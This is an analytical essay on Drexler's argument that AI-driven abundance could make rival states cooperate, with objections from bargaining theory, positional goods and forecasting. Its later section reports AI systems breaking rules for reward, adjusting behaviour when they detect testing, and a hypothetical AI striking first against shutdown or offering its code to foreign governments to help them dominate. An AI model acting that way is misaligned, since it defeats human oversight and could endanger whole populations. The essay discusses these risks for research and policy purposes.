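The plan goes back to Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He complained that there was no overlap between the technologies policymakers found credible and those that physics and engineering made realistic. He meant his milder assumptions, which he called "plausible" technologies, to bridge that gap, because officials could discuss them without embarrassment. The discussion would take place in "track two" diplomacy, unofficial talks in which participants can explore ideas their governments have not adopted.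 Participants could draft agreements and feed them into contingency planning.

Drexler expected reality eventually to give existing policy "a hard shove". Once AI was visibly transforming production, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd, and officials would need an alternative. If the groundwork was complete, people in many institutions would already know of one, and would know that their counterparts abroad did too. That shared knowledge matters in a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. The later essays keep this plan, but much of the pressure for change comes from fear of an uncontrolled arms race rather than from the prospect of abundance.

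Cotton-Barratt calls this approach "strategic judo" in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. On his reading, Drexler tries to arrange the situation so that powerful actors pursuing their own interests will push towards good outcomes, without anyone having to overpower them. Cotton-Barratt likes the approach, but he wants others to work out which concrete actions would be steps towards a Paretotopian world and what Drexler's strategic transformation would look like in practice. Drexler names mounting uncertainty as the trigger for the pivot, but his sketch does not specify what event would persuade rival governments to move at the same time.

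## Why rivals might still fight over an abundant future

Drexler's case works only if rivals mostly want things that growth can provide, foresee that growth, trust one another while power shifts, and keep control of their AI systems. Each condition faces serious objections, though few of the critics were responding to Drexler. Owen Cotton-Barratt discusses him by name. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung do so more briefly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites two of his essays. The other objections come from wider work on economics, forecasting and bargaining.

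### What rivals want

Some aims have no natural limit. A ruler who wants to spread a religion as widely as possible might have linear utility, and abundance does little to restrain such a ruler. Daniel Vallstrom's *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* suggests that even very advanced societies may gain too little from extra resources to bother colonising whole galaxies. If so, unbounded aims would be rare, but one powerful government that had them could still start a war.

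Other wants are limited, but growth can't satisfy them. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity, according to the subtitle of his 2026 article *The Mirage of Abundance*. Rendall and his co-authors cite the article as a counterpoint to Drexler's 2024 essay. According to his university profile, Tyssedal studies conflicts over goods that are hard or impossible to produce more of, such as pristine nature, urban housing and attractive jobs.

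As Tyssedal (2025) explains in *What is a positional good?*, Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976 for scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. These include status symbols, but also Old Master paintings and beautiful landscapes, which people may want without caring what anyone else has. Access to them usually depends on relative wealth. If two houses are for sale in a desirable neighbourhood, the two highest bidders get them. A party with 90 per cent of the world's resources can outbid a party with 10 per cent whether the total is 1 unit or 1,000, so a state with no interest in status could still want the larger share.

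Hirsch also thought that competition for these goods tends to be wasteful. As more people compete for the same leadership jobs, they all need more education to get a job that less education used to secure. States competing to control the same strait could likewise spend much of their new wealth cancelling out each other's efforts.

The best reply is Tyssedal's point that a fixed supply matters little in practice when good substitutes are available. Tyssedal adds that some limits are temporary, since a new road can relieve congestion. Cheap energy and manufacturing would presumably provide substitutes for a good deal of farmland and ore. But nothing can replace a holy site for those who revere it. Two groups that claim the same site could agree to a lottery, but they would need someone to run it and enforce the result. Abundance also makes it harder to buy one side off. If utility is logarithmic,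 a payment of 100 units is worth 7.7 doublings to a party that has half a unit, but only about a quarter of a doubling to one that has 500.

Drexler admits that his payoffs may undervalue sacred soil. He answers, half in jest, that each side can enjoy thwarting its adversary's supposed plans for world domination while fulfilling its own stated vision of peace. That might satisfy national pride, but it wouldn't settle who gets a sacred site that both sides claim.

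These conflicts might soften if wealth made people more cooperative. Vallstrom predicts that it does, but the experiments he collects have mixed results. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player rejects the split. When the sum is larger, the second player rejects unfair offers less often, but some studies found that the first player offers a smaller share. In the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse, people also give away a smaller share as the sum grows. Some experiments found people more willing to lie for bigger rewards, but rich people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did.

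The responders accept less when they have more to lose, as Drexler would expect of the weaker side. The proposers' behaviour is less encouraging, because it suggests that a stronger state might see its rival's patience as a chance to take more.

None of this applies well to states. Vallstrom reports that world output per person has risen by about 1,400 per cent since the industrial revolution began, yet he cites research that found no statistically significant decline in war casualties per head. This is discouraging, but it doesn't directly test Drexler's claim, because that growth came a few per cent at a time and no government had to decide whether to risk all of it at once.

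### Whether leaders will expect the expansion in time

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies two claims behind forecasts of very rapid change. The first, which it finds quite plausible, is that AI systems will improve very quickly once AI automates AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could then build radically new technologies within a couple of years. Few people have examined the second claim, because most have studied how capable AI might become, not how hard particular technologies are to develop.

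Epoch AI could think of only one public exception, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could build. He finds that such a system could double in size in a matter of weeks. At one doubling a month, solar capacity would grow about a thousandfold, Drexler's factor, in ten months. But power is only one part of an economy, and sceptics cited by Rendall and his co-authors point out that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

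Physical limits on growth would have to be severe to defeat Drexler's argument on their own, because it still holds if expansion falls well short of a thousandfold. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's judgement that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" unless countries agree to slow down. If output kept pace, it would multiply about 31 times in that decade, assuming a century's growth at 3.5 per cent a year. In Drexler's model, a party would then need an 85 per cent chance of success to justify a grab, compared with 92 per cent for a thousandfold expansion.

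Leaders would still have to believe the forecast of abundance. Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This disbelief may lower the risk of war for now, since few governments would attack to stop something they don't take seriously, but it also removes the restraint that expected abundance would provide. Leaders may well come to believe in AI's military power before they believe in abundance, because a successful cyberattack is easier to notice than a forecast of growth.

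Rivals could begin a last scramble for position while AI is advancing quickly and the tools for verifying agreements are still unfinished. They might seize territory or chip supplies to secure a larger share of what follows. A state that raised its share from 50 to 55 per cent would gain only 0.14 doublings. In Drexler's model, that gain justifies at most about a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying the expansion when 1,000 units are at stake, compared with 19 per cent when 1.5 units are at stake. Abundance therefore discourages small grabs as well as large ones, but only if leaders judge small risks accurately. Fifty moves that each carried a 1 per cent risk would together carry a risk of almost 40 per cent.

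Drexler's late pivot gives leaders a plan to adopt once they lose faith in competition, but it does less to restrain them before then, when a scramble would take place.

Public statements in 2026 suggest that Washington has not reached that point. President Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States would stay ahead of China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". American policy has been less consistent than these statements. The government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

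Rendall and his co-authors see no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Drexler similarly writes in a note to *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that China values stability and economic gains. If they are right, there is still time to avoid a full race, though China may feel it has to join one if it thinks the United States is already racing.

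### Whether promises hold while power shifts

Even if two rivals foresee abundance, each may fear what the other will do once it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises his argument that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, so its declining rival may prefer to act while it still can.

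Suppose A is pulling ahead of B, and each now holds half a unit. B could fight today with a 50 per cent chance of winning, but the war would destroy a fifth of the future total. B would take everything that remains if it won, and keep 1 per cent of its present half unit if it lost. If B stays at peace, A will later decide how much B gets.

When the future total is 1,000 units, war gives B an even chance of 800 units or 0.005. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth the same to B as a certain 2 units, the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. B therefore fights only if it expects A to leave it less than 2 units, or 0.2 per cent of the total.

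| When B chooses to fight | Unchanged total (1 unit) | Thousandfold total (1,000 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility: B expects a share below | 6% | 0.2% |
| Linear utility: B expects a share below | 40% | 40% |
| Logarithmic utility: B expects half, but sees a chance of being stripped to 0.005 units above | 45% | 48% |

In the last row, B fears a different outcome. A will either honour an even split or leave B with as little as it would have after losing a war. Abundance then makes almost no difference, because B is mainly comparing the chance of ruin if it fights with the chance of ruin if it trusts A. Abundance helps a great deal only if B can trust A to leave it at least a little.

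The best reply on Drexler's behalf is that A could give up 0.2 per cent of 1,000 units and lose only about 0.003 of a doubling. But those 2 units are twice the present wealth of the whole world, and B could buy many weapons with them. A might take them away for its own safety, even if it had no use for the wealth.

Drexler replies in his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that defensive stability is possible even when resources are very unequal, though he leaves a full exploration of security outside the essay's scope. Rendall and his co-authors mention the possibility that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. Either would solve the problem in principle. But Drexler expects overwhelming defences to arrive after the other capabilities he describes, and AI could shift the balance of power long before then.

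States have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would fight over AI. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could overestimate their chances.

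Some writers think the United States should race anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country spend extra time on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and his co-authors object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war and that Washington would use its lead for safety. An article in *War on the Rocks* defends arms races more generally, arguing that they have often been less dangerous than people assume. Drexler replies that the argument applies to gradual, predictable competition, and that AI development is neither gradual nor predictable.

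How frightened a declining state should be depends partly on whether AI favours attack or defence. Some analysts expect it to help attackers design biological weapons, find the submarines and mobile missile launchers a country relies on to retaliate, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and his co-authors report that Fearon thinks such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

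Drexler thinks AI can favour defence over attack. He proposes as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." For example, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made a pandemic organism. He recognises that such powerful monitoring could itself lead to dystopia. It would also require access to rivals' laboratories, so rivals would have to do much of the cooperating before the defence was in place. Rendall and his co-authors cite Drexler among the writers who want AI to favour defenders, and conclude that more research is needed on whether and how anyone can shift the balance between attack and defence.

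### Whether AI systems become parties

An AI system with its own aims would need a separate axis in Drexler's diagrams, and abundance might not give it a reason to leave humans a share.

Mohseni's paper is about the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and AI makes resources more productive in human hands. If AI makes those resources 1,000 times more productive, humans need only 0.1 per cent of the total to be as well off as before AI. This resembles Drexler's argument and makes a settlement between humans and AI look easy.

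But bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. In this example, an AI that cares nothing for humans and no longer needs their work has no reason to leave them even 0.1 per cent unless they can destroy more than 0.1 per cent of what it could produce. Abundance has made that requirement very low, but Mohseni worries that as AI becomes more capable, the same damage becomes an ever smaller fraction of its output, so humans may eventually fail to meet it.

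From then on, humans remain as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If its goals are insatiable, the care required approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable. Drexler assumes diminishing returns, but the evidence for this concerns people and gives little reason to expect the same of an AI. Mohseni notes Matthew Barnett's counterargument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

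AI with its own aims could also worsen human rivalries. Rendall and his co-authors describe a possible security dilemma in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down, so both have reason to strike first. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the AI race might accept the offer.

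In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler replies that people expect AI to want power and survival because evolution gave those drives to every intelligence they know. Developers train models to perform tasks, and the training objective does not include the model's survival. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but thinks designers can avoid giving it such goals. They can keep tasks bounded and leave decisions to people. They can also have competing systems criticise one another's plans, which he expects to prevent collusion.

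Some rivals may not design AI this way, and those that try may not get the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them get rewards. Their evidence includes reports on a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Frontier systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. This does not prove that today's systems have lasting aims of their own, but it shows that training for tasks does not reliably keep them within limits. A race would leave less time to fix this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

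### Questions that Drexler leaves underexplored

In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt lists important questions that Drexler says little about, though he acknowledges that Drexler sometimes touches on several of them. One is how concentrated economic power will become if only a few players can afford to build the largest models. Drexler's argument assumes that rivals are strong enough to make a power grab dangerous, so it would be much weaker if one company or state could impose its will on everyone else.

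Cotton-Barratt also asks which of AI's many effects will come first. Drexler gives an order for the capabilities that defence requires, but the danger of a last scramble depends on whether new weapons arrive before visible abundance and workable verification. Cotton-Barratt further asks how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong and where the path towards it branches. He also asks when misalignment should still worry people who accept Drexler's approach to safety, and what that implies for different actors' policies.

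He also asks what choices people really have about what to automate first. Rivals that automated weapons factories before inspection would have more to fear from each other when they reached abundance than rivals that automated inspection first.
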